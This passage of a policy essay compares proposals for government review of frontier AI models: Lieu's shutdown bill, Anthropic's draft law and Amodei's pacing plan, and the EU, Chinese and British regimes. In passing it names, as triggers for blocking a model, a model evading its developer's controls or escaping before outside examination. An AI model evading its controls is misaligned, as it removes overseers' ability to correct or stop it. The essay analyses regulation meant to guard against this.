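The override of state laws may be harder to agree on. In its September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. Developers would prefer one set of rules to 50, and a review with a firm federal deadline is much less useful if a state can add its own delay.

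Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower measure from Rep. Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This would give the government the power to recall models without restricting their release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill backed its compulsory Energy Department testing with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update. If delay costs $3 million a day, the figure given earlier, a company could find it cheaper to pay the minimum fine than to wait.

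None of these measures is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then. Democrats will then control Congress, and Maria Cantwell, who wants continuous testing against federal standards, could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale defined in the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

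In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He has a point about the standard of proof, since Lutnick didn't have to show that anyone would die. But Lutnick's legal authority was doubtful, and the draft would provide clear authority. Blocking a model would become harder overall only if the new law displaced the government's other powers or courts treated it as the only route.

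A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

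Unlike the 30 days in the executive order, this wait would slow the developer's own research, so the delays would accumulate. If a company produced four much stronger models in a row and waited 75 days after each, the waits would add up to 300 days. The real slowdown would be smaller because engineers could keep working with the older model. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it shapes the next one, so some accumulated delay is intended.

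It would also be difficult to enforce. Officials would have to define "much stronger" and know what a company's engineers were doing with a model that nobody outside the company had seen. The evaluators inside laboratories could check this, so the two parts of the plan depend on each other. Foreign developers would not have to wait, so the wait would do more harm than a delay before release.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry leader was seeking rules to protect it from competitors. Some of the plan fits that description. Anthropic can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, and if every company has to wait equally long, the leader keeps its lead.

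But if the wait applied only to models well beyond the existing ones, it would hurt the leading company most, because competitors could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. A company that only wanted protection would also be unlikely to ask for a government power to block its training runs. Sacks's charge applies better to the October draft, under which laboratories could pay their own evaluators, some state laws would disappear and officials would rarely be able to block a release. Neither proposal shows Anthropic's motives, but lawmakers can judge the rules by their effects on smaller developers without knowing them.

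### Europe, China and Britain

American legislators can also borrow from existing systems. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Governments still differ widely on whether a model needs approval.

#### The EU: duties without permission

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the criteria for "systemic risk". A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to meet them unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to wait for the Commission's answer before launching the model.

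The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

This largely removes the fear of an open-ended hold before release, and the two-week notice can give officials information while a model is still in training. However, the Commission will often be acting after people already have the model. That may be good enough for a closed model with a fixable jailbreak, but it is much less reassuring for published weights or for a model that could do serious damage in its first week.

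#### China: filing before launch

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing, so in practice it works as an approval rather than a notification. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the government had cleared it.

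The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. On separate sets of questions, a model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Providers can run these tests on their own models beforehand, which American developers cannot do with a classified benchmark. The regulator also publishes lists of the services it has accepted, which totaled 302 by the end of 2024.

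China has a more repeatable process than the United States, but much of it would not help a government worried about hacking. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and privacy. The list shows that a review can be precise and still serve political control. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered an internal model like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

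#### Britain: testing without power

Developers in Britain don't have to wait for the government before releasing a model, so they need no review deadline or right of appeal. UK AISI's influence comes from testing well and publishing its findings. That makes the British system the easiest for companies to accept and the least likely to turn into political control. It is also the easiest to leave, as Anthropic showed when it reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1. A law requiring developers to give UK AISI access, but no say over release, would prevent this without creating a licence.

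### Which design answers which fear?

The SAFE AI Act best suits people whose main fear is that a dangerous model will escape or be stolen before anyone outside the company has examined it. It is the only one of the four that clearly covers models before a company uses them internally, and it doesn't rely on testers paid by developers. But it would give the government a large say in how companies do research, and the government would need many more expert staff than CAISI has now.

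For developers who fear an open-ended wait, the merger review system is the best one to copy. Review would last 30 days, with one extension for a stated reason, and developers could then release the model unless the government went to court. The drawback is that an understaffed CAISI would sometimes not finish its tests before a model was released. Fees would make this rarer, and a recall power like the one in Lieu's bill would limit the damage from closed models.

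People who worry most about political control have good reason to like the EU's approach, because officials who can't withhold permission have less to trade for favours. The drawback is that some harm will happen before the government can respond. For anyone who can't accept that, orders that lapse after 30 days would be the next best protection. A determined administration could keep renewing them, but it would have to produce evidence each time.

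The best safeguard against industry capture would be to have the government assign testers and pay them from a common fund. Congress could add this to any of the bills. Developers would lose the freedom to choose evaluators they trust with their secrets, and officials would have to keep politics out of the assignments.
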